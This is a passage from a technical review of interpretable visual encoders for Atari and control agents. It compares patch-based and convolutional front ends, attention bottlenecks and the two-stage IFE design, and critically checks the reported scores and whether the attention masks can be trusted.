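The mixed designs with kernel sizes 2 and 16 have almost the same overlap between neighbouring windows, 7 and 6 pixels, but their errors differ by 1.9 points, so overlap alone cannot explain the results. Reducing the image in small steps rather than one large one seems to matter more. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of kernels per layer to keep the computation roughly equal, which may account for part of the difference.

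*Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) offers another explanation for the benefit of early convolutions. It argues that scaling values and removing negative ones between the layers stabilises training and makes the tokens more diverse. The convolutional version it tests still ends in a non-overlapping layer with kernel size 8. Xiao and colleagues found no benefit from adding similar operations after a single patch layer (23.3% error with them, 23.2% without), so these operations probably need several layers to help, if they help at all.

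A purer test of overlap keeps the single layer and only widens its windows. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) did this without changing the number of tokens, and found that overlap made classifiers more robust to damaged images, such as those with added noise or altered contrast. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a stack of overlapping convolutions was more accurate on ordinary images, but patches were more robust on images unlike the training data. This second experiment again replaced one layer with several, so its result does not directly contradict the first.

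### Tests with agents

Evidence from reinforcement learning is more limited. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) replaced the convolutional encoder with a small transformer that has roughly the same number of weights and divides its input into 8×8-pixel patches. The agent learned to solve control tasks from images, so an encoder can work without overlapping convolutions.

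An agent with a sharper map may still learn less efficiently. In *Evaluating Vision Transformer Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Tao, Reda and van de Panne (2022) compared transformers with a strong convolutional agent. The convolutional agent generally performed better, even when the transformers were trained on additional tasks to improve their features. All three kinds of additional task did help the transformers.

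A more recent comparison had a similar result. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025), an agent with a pretrained convolutional encoder averaged 882.8 points on three control tasks at 500,000 steps, and one with a pretrained transformer averaged 809.1. But the encoders were pretrained differently, and the averages come from only three runs.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the first layer, because transformers also differ from convolutional networks in all the later layers. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) notes that transformers start with fewer built-in assumptions about images, which can make them learn less from limited data. They could therefore perform worse than convolutional encoders even if dividing the image into patches did no harm.

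Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *V-Simba* that the design of visual encoders has had little attention compared with learning algorithms. Researchers have often introduced new encoders together with new algorithms, they note, which hides the encoder's contribution. Their agent matches or beats leading methods on 29 control tasks. Its encoder begins with a 3×3 convolution with stride 2, then takes the largest value in each 2×2 block. This produces a 21×21 grid, the same size as one made from 4×4-pixel tiles.

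By the receptive-field formula, each position in this grid has a window 5 pixels wide, and the windows start 4 pixels apart, so neighbours overlap by one pixel. A strong agent can therefore start from features almost as local as those of tiles, as long as overlapping convolutions come later, as they do here. Kim and colleagues did not test whether removing the last pixel of overlap matters.

Pham and Cangelosi come closest to a controlled test. They report comparable performance for their two-stage encoder and the version with overlapping convolutions in its first stage.

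## Can the agent be forced to see through its attention map and still play well?

A mask that only scales a feature map does not force an agent to rely on the places it highlights, because later layers still receive the dimmed positions and can learn large weights that undo the dimming. A stricter design adds a bottleneck after the mask, a narrow stage through which all information from the image must pass before the agent can act. The agent cannot use what the bottleneck leaves out, so the mask becomes a better guide to its decisions, but the bottleneck may also leave out something the agent needs.

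### The first attention agents

Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues built an early agent of this kind in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015). Its encoder turns a single frame into a 7×7 map with 256 features per position. An attention network gives the 49 positions weights that add up to one, and the agent sums the weighted feature vectors. Only the resulting 256 numbers reach a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries information from one time step to the next.

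After 5 million training steps, this agent scored 7,263 in Seaquest, where DQN scored 1,284, and it also clearly beat DQN in Gopher. It tied in Tutankham and lost in Space Invaders. In Breakout it scored 11 points against DQN's 241. Attention caused only part of that shortfall, since an agent with an LSTM and no attention scored 72. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the LSTM on sequences that were too short, but longer sequences did not close the gap. The weighted sum may also contribute, since it discards position just as sum-pooling does.

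Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, avoided this problem by leaving out the sum over positions. Their agent, Region-Sensitive Rainbow, computes two masks, P₁ and P₂, scales the 7×7 feature map I with each, and adds the two copies position by position. All 3,136 numbers still reach the later layers, so there is no bottleneck. The two masks are also less independent than separate pictures of them suggest, because

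$$P_1 \odot I + P_2 \odot I = (P_1 + P_2) \odot I$$

where ⊙ means multiplying every feature at a position by that position's weight. The later layers receive only the combined effect, with no sign of which mask brightened a position.

Region-Sensitive Rainbow beat the researchers' own run of the ordinary Rainbow agent in seven of eight games and tied in Pong. Its largest gain, 555% in Space Invaders, is misleading because the ordinary agent scored 3,001 in that run but 18,789 in its original publication. Against the published score, the gain is 5%. The module's benefit evidently depends on the rest of the agent, since in BeamRider it raised Rainbow's score by 51%, but the version that Nikulin and colleagues trained with PPO did far worse than a plain encoder.

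### An agent that queries the image

Mott and colleagues combined a real bottleneck with a way to keep track of position. Their encoder turns each frame into a 27×20 map with 128 features per position, or 69,120 numbers. The agent splits the features at each position into a key of 8 numbers, which helps determine how much attention the position gets, and a value of 120 numbers, which holds the content to pass on. It then attaches the same 64 position signals to both, so a key has 72 numbers and a value has 184.

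An LSTM chooses the actions. At each step, a small network uses the LSTM's previous state to compute four queries of 72 numbers, one for each attention head. The agent compares query n with the key K at every row i and column j by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products:

$$\tilde{A}^n_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{72} q^n_l\, K_{ijl}$$

A large result means a good match. The softmax function turns these results into positive weights that add up to one over the whole map:

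$$A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}^n_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i'j'})}$$

These weights are the attention mask. The agent uses them to add up the values V from all 540 positions, which gives one answer per head:

$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij}\, V_{ijc}, \qquad c = 1, \dots, 184$$

The four answers contain 736 numbers, about 1/94 as many as the original map. The LSTM also receives the queries, its last action and the last reward, but all its information about the new frame comes from the answers.

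This is top-down attention because the queries come from the agent's memory, and the agent computes them before it processes the new frame. But the keys depend on the frame, so the mask does too, and a query for enemies can match them wherever they have moved.

### How the position signals work

The 64 position signals, which Mott and colleagues call the spatial basis, are fixed wave patterns laid over the grid. One of them, for example, has the form

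$$S_{ij} = \cos\left(\frac{\pi u i}{27}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\pi v j}{20}\right)$$

where u and v set how quickly the wave changes down and across the map. Eight waves along each axis combine into 8 × 8 = 64 patterns. If a head puts all its weight on one position, its answer contains that position's signals unchanged, and the LSTM can work out the location from them.

Queries, too, can use the signals, either to find a type of object anywhere on the screen or to check a particular place whatever it contains. In Enduro, a racing game, one head scanned the horizon for cars and then followed them, while another mostly attended to the area just ahead of the player's car. Mott and colleagues also pasted a fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired.

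Even with the spatial basis, summing can lose the information about which object is where. Suppose a head gives equal weight to a ball with content b at position p and a paddle with content d at position r. Its answer contains the averages (b + d)/2 and (p + r)/2, which stay the same if the ball and the paddle swap places. If the content features do not already record the positions, the agent can avoid this confusion by giving one object more weight or using a separate head for each. The bottleneck therefore favours masks that pick out single objects, which are also the easiest to read. In the two games where the researchers plotted the weights, some heads were sharply focused, but others were diffuse.

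### Scores on 57 games

Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two others that had no attention bottleneck. Both used a deeper convolutional encoder, and one also had an LSTM. The table shows human-normalised scores over 57 Atari games.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% |
| No attention, no LSTM | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| No attention, with LSTM | 45.0% | 1222.0% |

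The attention agent looks clearly better here, but the scores for individual games are more balanced. It beat the agent without an LSTM in 26 games, lost in 26 and tied in five. Some of the differences were enormous. The attention agent scored 1,844% in Berzerk, compared with 40% for the other agent, but only 12% in Chopper Command, compared with 5,885%. It also failed almost completely in Battle Zone, Kangaroo and Tennis, where the other agent played above human level.

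The bottleneck may hurt performance more when one network has to play many games. Among agents each trained on all 57 games at once, the attention agent was ahead in 22 games and behind in 34.

The attention agent's higher median in the main comparison does not show that attention improves play, because the agents differ in other ways. The attention agent has a smaller encoder than the other two, a convolutional memory that they lack, and settings tuned on six of the games. The LSTM agent should have shown how much memory contributes, but it scored below 10% in 20 games, including Pong, so something probably went wrong in its training. A fairer test would compare the attention agent with the same agent without attention.

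The scores show that an agent can play many games very well when all its information about each frame passes through 736 numbers. They are weaker evidence of how efficiently it learns.

### Does it matter where the queries come from?

In a second experiment, Mott and colleagues removed the LSTM's influence on attention. They trained two agents with bottom-up attention, in which the mask depends only on the encoder's output. One learned its queries during training and then kept them fixed. The other had no queries and weighted each position by the size of its key. Both agents were otherwise identical to the original, and each trained for 2 billion frames, ten times the usual number.

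| Game | Top-down | Fixed queries | Key size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |

The median score across the seven games was 541.1% for top-down attention, 274.7% for fixed queries and 274.5% for key size. The two lower medians are those agents' Enduro scores, and all three agents did equally well in Enduro. The individual games are better evidence, and top-down attention won five of them by a wide margin.

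Seaquest is the exception, and the researchers suggest this is because its enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. But the agent that used key size also had bottom-up attention, and it scored only 49.4%. The result could also be due to chance, since the top-down agent scored 546.5% in Seaquest in the 57-game comparison and 28.2% here.

The experiment supports using memory to direct attention, at least in games like the seven tested. But the attention agent had beaten or tied the agent without an LSTM in all seven games in the main comparison. Nobody has shown that top-down queries help in games such as Tennis, where the attention agent failed.

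### Passing on only the selected places

A softmax gives every position some weight, so information can leak in from areas that look dark on the map. Mott and colleagues found, however, that removing the smallest weights did little harm in four games. Hard attention prevents such leaks by selecting a few places and discarding the rest. It can select patches directly from the image, before any encoder. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this arrangement among the standard kinds of attention.

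Hard selection is difficult to train by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the result. If an agent keeps the ten highest-ranked patches, a slight rise in the eleventh patch's rating changes nothing until that patch overtakes the tenth, when the output jumps. The gradient is therefore zero except at the jump, where it is undefined.

Sorokin and colleagues tried to get around this in 2015 with an agent that picks one position at random, with probabilities set by its attention weights, and makes picks that lead to higher reward more likely. This gives a usable but noisy learning signal. They had to start from the convolutional layers of their trained soft-attention agent, and the new agent still scored less than half as much as that one in Seaquest (3,005 against 7,263). It never learned that the submarine has to surface regularly to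 survive.

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) trained their agent without gradients in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. The agent shrinks the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide. Each patch assigns attention weights that sum to one across all the patches, based on their contents, and the agent keeps the ten patches with the highest total weight. It passes only the row and column of each patch's centre to an LSTM with 16 units, which chooses the action from these 20 numbers without any information about colours or shapes.

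The map is as precise as the patches, which come straight from the image, so it has none of the displacement caused by stretching a coarse mask. The whole agent has just 3,667 parameters. Tang and colleagues trained it with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that generates a population of agents with slightly different parameters, tests them all, and generates the next population around the most successful ones. This requires only each agent's score, so jumps in the output don't interfere with training.

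In CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, the attention-based agent averaged 914 points over 100 test runs, above the 900-point threshold for solving the task. An ordinary PPO agent averaged 865. In DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs, the attention-based agent averaged 1,125, above the required 750. When driving, it attended mostly to the edges of the road, and it attended to a bend before steering into it.

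### From patches to regions

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), Pinto and Tavares narrowed the bottleneck further by replacing the patches with proto-objects, connected regions of similar colour that may or may not correspond to real objects. Their agent reduces the image to at most eight colours and describes each region with 11 numbers, including its colour, area and centre. A CarRacing frame contains about 13 regions on average. The agent selects one and passes on only the two coordinates of its centre.

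The proto-object agent has 1,406 parameters and averaged 910.39 points in CarRacing. The researchers retrained the patch-based agent on the same reduced budget, about an eighth of the original, and it averaged 888.69. The proto-object agent took 36.5 hours to train on an ordinary processor, while the patch-based agent took 97 hours with a graphics card.

In DoomTakeCover, the agent that selected one region scored 930.68, not significantly different from the patch-based agent's 959.27. A larger version that selected ten regions scored 1,192.82. The one-region agent's attention map showed that it ignored the fireballs, watched only the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. The monsters aim at the player's current position, so constant movement is a good defence. Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch-based agent may use the same strategy even though it highlights fireballs.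 If so, even a hard selection can highlight things that the agent ignores.

### What hard selection gives up

Evolution needs many trials. In every generation, Tang and colleagues tested 256 candidates on 16 CarRacing tracks each. Pinto and Tavares report that the original experiments ran for 2,000 generations, which adds up to about 8.2 million drives of up to 1,000 steps each. That is at most about 8.2 billion steps, compared with 50 million in traditional Atari training.

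Training with CMA-ES also limits the agent to a very small network, because this evolution strategy keeps a table of how every parameter varies with every other. The table has about 13 million entries for the patch-selecting agent. The standard Atari network has 1.7 million weights, so its table would have almost 3 trillion entries. Other evolution strategies can train larger networks.

The two halves of the agent also adapt to each other. Once the LSTM has learned to steer using one kind of region, changing what the attention module selects makes the LSTM's inputs meaningless, even if the new choice would eventually be better. Pinto and Tavares found that evolution therefore tended to settle on an early attention strategy.

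The range of tasks is also narrow. Both agents succeeded at tasks where a few positions nearly determine the right action. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, a ghost may be a threat or a target depending on its colour, which coordinates don't show. The agent could convey the difference indirectly, for example by always ranking dangerous ghosts first, but this code would have to evolve. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that locations may not be enough for more complicated tasks, and their design would also let the agent pass on features of each patch.

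Discarding most of the image made the patch-selecting agent robust to small visual changes. When the researchers altered the colours in CarRacing, it still averaged 866 points, while the PPO agent dropped to 505. But the patch-selecting agent followed a fake second lane when they added one beside the road. When they filled the background with random noise and trained a new agent from scratch on those images, it selected only patches of noise.

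*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) reports a similar weakness. The patch-selecting agent scored 901 points on the original background but between −107 and −56 when the background was replaced with each of four unfamiliar pictures. Adding an attention layer in front of the agent raised these low scores to between 171 and 661, but lowered the score on the original background to 801. Training took about ten days on 256 processors.

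### Attention bottlenecks in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 agent remains a standard comparison, and Pham and Cangelosi used it as their baseline for interpretable agents in 2025. Newer designs are meant to confine attention to a compact region while still allowing training with gradients.

One way is to restrict the shape of the mask. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) describes an agent whose gaze is a single smooth, bell-shaped region defined by five numbers. An additional objective trains the gaze by comparing how different gazes affect the agent's return. Such a region is easy to read, but it can't cover two distant objects without also covering the space between them.

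Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention from Action, for Action*, instead split the training into two stages. Their robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In the first stage, a module called Seeker forms a query from the task and the robot's state and uses it to compute a weighted sum of image features, much as Mott and colleagues did. Seeker learns by predicting the demonstrated actions from this sum. The researchers then freeze Seeker and crop the image to a box around the patches that hold 80% of its attention. In the second stage, a separate network learns to act from the crop. No gradient has to pass through the selection, because Seeker has already finished learning.

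With 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, robots using Seeker succeeded in 62.6% of attempts, compared with 42.6% for the best rival in the main comparison, which chose its crops by fixed rules, and 32.5% for a policy without cropping. On three tasks with a real robot, Seeker succeeded in 76.7% of attempts and the best rival in 48.3%. The bottleneck is only partial because the robot also uses uncropped images from a camera on its wrist. Including Seeker's preparation, training took 1.5 to 1.8 times the resources needed for the policy alone.

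A policy that received Seeker's weighted sum in place of the crop succeeded in only 41.6% of attempts, probably because the crop preserves the spatial arrangement of its contents and the sum does not. This result is consistent with the strong Atari scores of 2019, because fitting parts together requires more precision than most Atari games, and the 2019 agent had four answers and explicit position signals.

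The results suggest that a bottleneck alone may not be enough to make attention sharp. When Seeker learned only by predicting actions, its maps were often too broad to give a compact crop. Zhuang and colleagues had to train a second module to choose a smaller box inside the first one's box, and penalise attention that fell outside the smaller box. Letting Seeker revise its query twice after looking at the image, instead of looking only once, raised success by 10.0 percentage points on one task and 13.3 on another.

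Such a module may be harder to train in a game-playing agent, because a demonstration supplies the correct action at every step, whereas a reward may arrive long after the decision that led to it. The second stage carries over more easily. Seeker's box determines which pixels from the main camera reach the policy, but an ordinary convolutional network then processes them, and its features need not be readable.

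## What happens when a readable stage is separated from a stage free to suit the agent?

Pham and Cangelosi wanted a mask as sharp as small tiles allow, but they also wanted to keep the overlapping convolutions that help an agent learn. Their encoder, the Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE), therefore has two stages. The first cuts the image into tiles and gives each one a weight, and the second turns the weighted tiles into whatever features suit the agent. A person reads only the mask between the two stages. Reward trains both stages together, whereas the robots with Seeker first learned where to look and then learned how to act.

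### From pixels to a mask

Pham and Cangelosi call the first stage Human-Understandable Encoding. In their main version, it receives the usual stack of four 84×84 greyscale frames. A convolution with kernel size 3 and stride 3 reduces the stack to a 28×28 feature map, and another with kernel size 2 and stride 2 reduces that to 14×14. Because each stride equals its kernel size and the windows fit the image exactly, each of the 196 positions corresponds to its own 6×6-pixel tile, and the mask stays aligned with the image when enlarged. A window in the last layer of the standard Atari encoder covers 36 times the area of one of these tiles.

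A small network then scores the tiles. It has a fully connected layer with 512 units, followed by one with a single output, and it turns the feature vector z of tile i into a score e. A softmax converts the scores into weights, and each weight multiplies its tile's features:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{196}\exp(e_k)}, \qquad z_i^{\text{masked}} = \alpha_i z_i$$

Suppose an image had only four tiles, with scores 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10.39, so the first tile gets a weight of 0.71 and the others get 0.10 each. If the second tile's score also rises to 2, the first tile's weight falls to 0.44, although nothing in the first tile has changed.

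On the real grid, the same gap in scores has much less effect. One tile with a score of 2 among 195 tiles with a score of 0 gets only 4% of the weight. To get 90%, it would need a score of about 7.5.

The scoring network looks at one tile at a time, with the same weights for every tile. Dividing one attention weight by another gives

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = \exp(e_i - e_j)$$

so the relative brightness of two tiles never depends on the rest of the screen. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man gets the same score next to the player as on the far side of the maze, as long as it looks the same within its tile. The mask is therefore a better guide to which kinds of tile the agent generally treats as important than to what decided a particular move. This also helps to explain why the masks are so consistent from frame to frame, which Pham and Cangelosi count as an advantage over an agent with four attention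 heads.

### From the mask to an action

The masked features stay in their 14×14 grid rather than being summed over positions, so the later layers still receive the location of everything the first stage passes on. Pham and Cangelosi call the second stage Agent-Friendly Encoding and place no restrictions on its design.

In the main version, this stage consists of a max-pooling layer, two residual blocks and another pooling layer. The first pooling layer takes the largest value in each overlapping 3×3 group of neighbouring positions. A residual block passes its input through two 3×3 convolutions and adds the result to the input, so the convolutions only have to learn a correction. The blocks come from the larger encoder of IMPALA, a reinforcement learning system from 2018.

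The receptive-field formula gives each position a window 18 pixels wide after the first pooling layer. Each of the four convolutions in the residual blocks adds 24 pixels, for a total of 114, which is wider than the whole frame. The features that reach the action-choosing layers no longer correspond to particular tiles, and nobody is expected to read them.

The argument for separating the stages is that a designer can make the tiles as small as the mask requires and still choose the second stage purely for learning efficiency. The design needs no memory or evolution strategy. The explanation requires no extra runs of the network, because the agent already computes the mask when it chooses an action.

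The softmax may still make learning harder because, like any normalised mask, it shrinks the features. At the start of training, when all 196 scores are similar, each weight is about 0.005, and the learning signal that returns to the first stage shrinks by the same factor. Pham and Cangelosi train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the signal, which probably offsets much of this. But the signal is also weaker for tiles with low weights than for tiles with high ones, so early differences in weight could reinforce themselves.

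### Scores on 57 games

The main test used a fast version of Rainbow from Schmidt and Schmied's *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021). Pham and Cangelosi trained agents on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each, a quarter of the traditional amount. They compared four encoders, and the table uses their column labels. The baseline is presumably the Rainbow agent with its own encoder. The second row is the two-stage design with overlapping convolutions in its first stage.

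| Encoder | Labelled "median" | Labelled "mean" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 922.43% | 139.75% |
| Overlapping convolutions with attention | 955.48% | 145.99% |
| Readable stage alone | 896.16% | 133.52% |
| Both stages | 944.36% | 157.21% |

The labels on the baseline's mean and median must have been swapped. If the median were 922.43%, at least 29 games would have scores that high. For the mean to be only 139.75%, the other 28 games would have to average about −671%, and in most Atari games a score cannot fall nearly that far below random play. Schmidt and Schmied's own results have the expected pattern of a mean (1,174.2%) well above the median (205.7%).

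With the labels corrected, the readable stage alone trails the baseline by about 3% in the mean and 4.5% in the median. This is a small loss for an encoder that has only tiles and a mask, and these results show little of the trade-off between readability and performance that motivated the design. Adding the second stage raises the mean by 5% and the median by 18%, putting the complete IFE ahead of the baseline on both.

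Comparing the second and fourth rows is the fairest test of non-overlapping windows because only the first-stage convolutions differ. The non-overlapping version has a 1% lower mean and an 8% higher median. Non-overlapping windows therefore do not seem to hurt performance much when an overlapping stage follows them. The gain over the readable stage alone is harder to interpret because the second stage adds both layers and overlap. Testing a second stage of the same depth without overlap would separate the two effects.

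All these differences may be due to chance. Pham and Cangelosi do not report how many times they trained each agent or how much the scores varied. The evaluation method can also shift an agent's score by more than most of the gaps in the table. An agent's play fluctuates during training, and Schmidt and Schmied found that saving and testing twice as many snapshots raised its apparent performance by about 10%.

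Some agents also learned to do nothing, which left the screen static and gave them nothing new to learn from. Pham and Cangelosi had to run several experiments on games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge. They do not say whether all four encoders got the same number of attempts, or which runs went into the averages.

The baseline looks weak. Its mean is 21% lower and its median 32% lower than those Schmidt and Schmied published. Shorter training doesn't explain the gap, because Schmidt and Schmied trained for only 10 million frames, or 40 million if they counted one frame in four.

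The games do not explain the lower median either. Schmidt and Schmied used 53 games, and adding four more could have reduced their median to about 192% at worst. Part of the gap may come from evaluation, because they reported the best snapshot for each game. Still, matching this baseline is easier than matching the published agent. Pham and Cangelosi have released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

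### The comparison with four attention heads

Pham and Cangelosi also compared the IFE agent with the four-headed agent of Mott and colleagues on Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man, Defender and Breakout. The IFE agent had a median score of 1,549.71% and a mean of 1,969.82%, while the four-headed agent had a median of 1,513.4% and a mean of 1,796.6%. The scores that Mott and colleagues published for the six games give the same median and mean for their agent to within a percentage point, so the "median" and "mean" labels are correct.

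The choice of games strongly affects the comparison. Pham and Cangelosi say they used only six because the older agent had no open-source code and took a lot of resources to train. But a team had put code online from its attempt to reimplement that agent for a 2019 reproducibility challenge, and Mott and colleagues had published scores for 57 games, all but one of which the two studies share. On its full set, the four-headed agent had a mean score of 1,649.0% and a median of 407.1%, far above the IFE agent's 944.36% and 157.21%.

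The amount of training differs even more than Pham and Cangelosi suggest. They give 200 million frames for the four-headed agent and 50 million for their own. However, Mott and colleagues used 2 billion frames in their test of top-down attention, and the learning curves for their main comparison extend to about 3 billion. The four-headed agent therefore probably learned from 40 to 60 times as many frames as the IFE agent, which makes the IFE agent's scores on the six games more impressive and its deficit on the full set less surprising.

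This efficiency may not come from the readable encoder. Rainbow replays past experience many times, while the four-headed agent learned with a different algorithm. Schmidt and Schmied's agent, which has no attention mask, already had a mean score of 1,207% and a median of 1,418% on the same six games.

Different human reference scores could account for the IFE agent's entire lead of 173 percentage points in the six-game mean. In Boxing, Mott and colleagues list 832.5% for an ordinary agent, which is what a perfect 100 points gives if the human scored 12.1. Schmidt and Schmied list a human score of 4.3, which turns the same 100 points into 2,379%. Switching lists can therefore add up to 258 percentage points to the six-game mean through Boxing alone. Pham and Cangelosi do not say which list they used.

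### What the published masks add

The rest of the evidence is pictures and videos. To show that the IFE works with other algorithms, Pham and Cangelosi built it into A3C-LSTM, in which several copies of an agent with an LSTM play in parallel. This agent learns from its current play without replaying old experience. Its second stage has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer in place of the residual blocks.

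The A3C-LSTM agent receives a single frame at a time, so frame stacking cannot leave trails in its mask. In examples from eight games, including Pong, Breakout and Star Gunner, the bright patches lie on recognisable objects. These examples show that the first stage can produce a sharp mask under another algorithm. However, Pham and Cangelosi give no scores for this version and acknowledge that they did not study its learning efficiency, so the mask's effect on performance is unknown.

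In another experiment, Pham and Cangelosi took an agent trained on Krull and ran it on Hero, then did the reverse. The masks still picked out objects in the unfamiliar game. The researchers conclude that some of what the encoder learned carried over to the new game and that the mask remains reliable on images unlike those in training.

An agent trained only on Krull has never learned which objects matter in Hero, so a clear mask in Hero is not evidence that it has found them. A less favourable explanation is that the scoring network may simply have learned to favour tiles that stand out from a plain background. That would produce clear masks in almost any Atari game, whether or not the agent could play it well. Pham and Cangelosi report clear masks in all 57 games "regardless of the scoring performance".

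The same problem affects the examples of unreadable masks from the four-headed agent. The project's website, *pay attention to windows*, presents four games in which that agent supposedly plays well but attends almost at random. Its normalised scores were good in Boxing (743.6%) and Crazy Climber (643.9%). But it scored 12.3% in Chopper Command, hardly better than random play, and 64.1% in Ice Hockey, where an agent without attention reached 241.0%. An agent that has not learned a game may not have learned where to look either, in which case a confused mask would show its attention accurately.

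### Can the second stage undo the mask?

The IFE's mask only scales features, so later layers can in principle undo the scaling. In the four-tile example, the mask reduces features from the dark tiles to about a tenth of their strength, and weights ten times as large would fully restore them.

The second stage cannot amplify all the dark tiles without also amplifying the bright ones, because its convolutions apply the same weights at every position. But it can amplify features that occur only in dark tiles. The fully connected layers that follow have separate weights for each position, so they can also compensate for a part of the screen that is always dark, such as a score counter.

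The first stage can also offset its own mask by producing larger features, since nothing limits their size. A feature with a strength of 10 in a dark tile reaches the second stage at 0.96, while a feature with a strength of 1 in the bright tile reaches it at 0.71. The dark tile then has more influence, even though it looks less important in the picture. Multiplying each tile's weight by the length of its feature vector would show more accurately what the second stage receives.

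When Mott and colleagues removed every weight below a tenth of the largest one, their agent's scores were 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest. The uncertainties ranged from 11 to 29 percentage points, so a modest loss is possible, but the agent did not depend heavily on its smallest weights.

Pham and Cangelosi report no such test, and the result for the older agent does not apply to theirs. The older agent sums its features over all positions, so a faint feature mixes with everything else and is hard to recover. The IFE keeps each tile in its own place in the grid, so a faint feature is easier to recover. The cutoff would also have to be stricter to catch every case, since the dark tiles in the four-tile example have 14% of the largest weight and would pass it.

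Even a mask that hid the dark tiles completely would show only where information entered the second stage, not how the agent used it. Two agents could have identical masks in Pong and move their paddles in opposite directions. Like any attention mask, Pham and Cangelosi's shows only locations, though they say it shows both "what" and "where".

A single mask also merges the parts of the image that an agent uses for different purposes. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, Mott and colleagues found that one attention head mainly influenced the choice of action, while another influenced the estimate of future reward. Pham and Cangelosi consider several heads inconsistent and harder to interpret. Their single mask is easier to view, but it cannot separate what influences the action from what influences the reward estimate.

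### Other ways to separate the stages

A designer can also apply the mask to the image itself, which avoids displacement even if every convolution in the agent overlaps. SSINet, an earlier design that Saulières describes, does this with a network that produces a mask for the image. It is trained so that the agent should behave the same with the masked image as with the original, and the mask should keep as little of the image as possible. The IFE has neither requirement. Its softmax makes the weights sum to one, but a mask that spreads the weight evenly also sums to one, so only the reward favors a concentrated mask.

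*Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Khetarpal and Precup, describes a separate attention module that learns to select regions without human labels and plugs into existing agents. Its main purpose is to improve learning rather than to explain the agent, which is further reason to doubt that selecting regions must lower performance.

A recent image classifier deals more directly with the danger that later layers undo the mask. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train one network to produce a mask M for an image x and a second network to classify the result. Where the mask is dark, they replace the image with random noise N that has the same average and spread as the image:

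$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N$$

If a pixel has a mask value of 0.1, a later layer can multiply it by ten, but the result is x + 9N, where the noise N has nine times the weight of the original pixel x. In the IFE, the same multiplication returns the original feature exactly.

Formby and colleagues must also stop the mask from becoming uniformly grey, so they penalise any departure from a target distribution in which most values lie close to 0 or 1. A simple penalty on the total of the mask values would not work, because the network could reduce it by dimming the whole image. The target distribution averages 0.29, so the mask should hide most of the image. A second penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and a third keeps the classifier's features similar for the masked and unmasked image.

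The classifier learns from both versions of each image, and its accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks. This supports the idea that a strict first stage can coexist with an unrestricted second stage. The mask could still mislead. The network that produces it sees the entire image and trains together with the classifier, so it could learn to encode the answer in the shape of the region it keeps. The scoring network in the IFE is less able to do this because it sees only one tile at a time.

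Formby and colleagues did not test their method on agents that learn from reward. Fresh noise in every frame would make an agent's value estimates fluctuate even when the game had not changed, which could slow learning. In many games, an agent also needs to see several objects at once, and a target that hides the same share of every frame may suit a photograph of one animal better than a screen full of enemies.

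## What is gained and lost when pixels are replaced by objects or named concepts?

In the designs discussed so far, the agent learns which parts of the image to emphasise, and the features it extracts have no names. A designer can instead give the agent an image that another program has already divided into objects, or replace the image with facts about the objects, such as the height of the ball. People can read these inputs directly, and sometimes they can also read the policy that uses them.

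### A scale from pixels to properties

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual stack of greyscale frames with five more abstract inputs. Object masks keep the pixels inside a box around each object and black out the rest. Binary masks fill the boxes with white, which preserves where objects are but not what they look like. Class masks give each kind of object its own shade, and class planes put each kind on a separate black-and-white image. The most abstract input is a list of properties, such as each object's position and size, with no image. A program called OCAtari supplies the objects for all five inputs, whereas an attention mask comes from the agent.

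The researchers trained PPO agents on each input in 12 Atari games, with three random seeds and 40 million frames per agent. The table shows scores for seven of the games, each an interquartile mean over 30 episodes.

| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Class planes | Property list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
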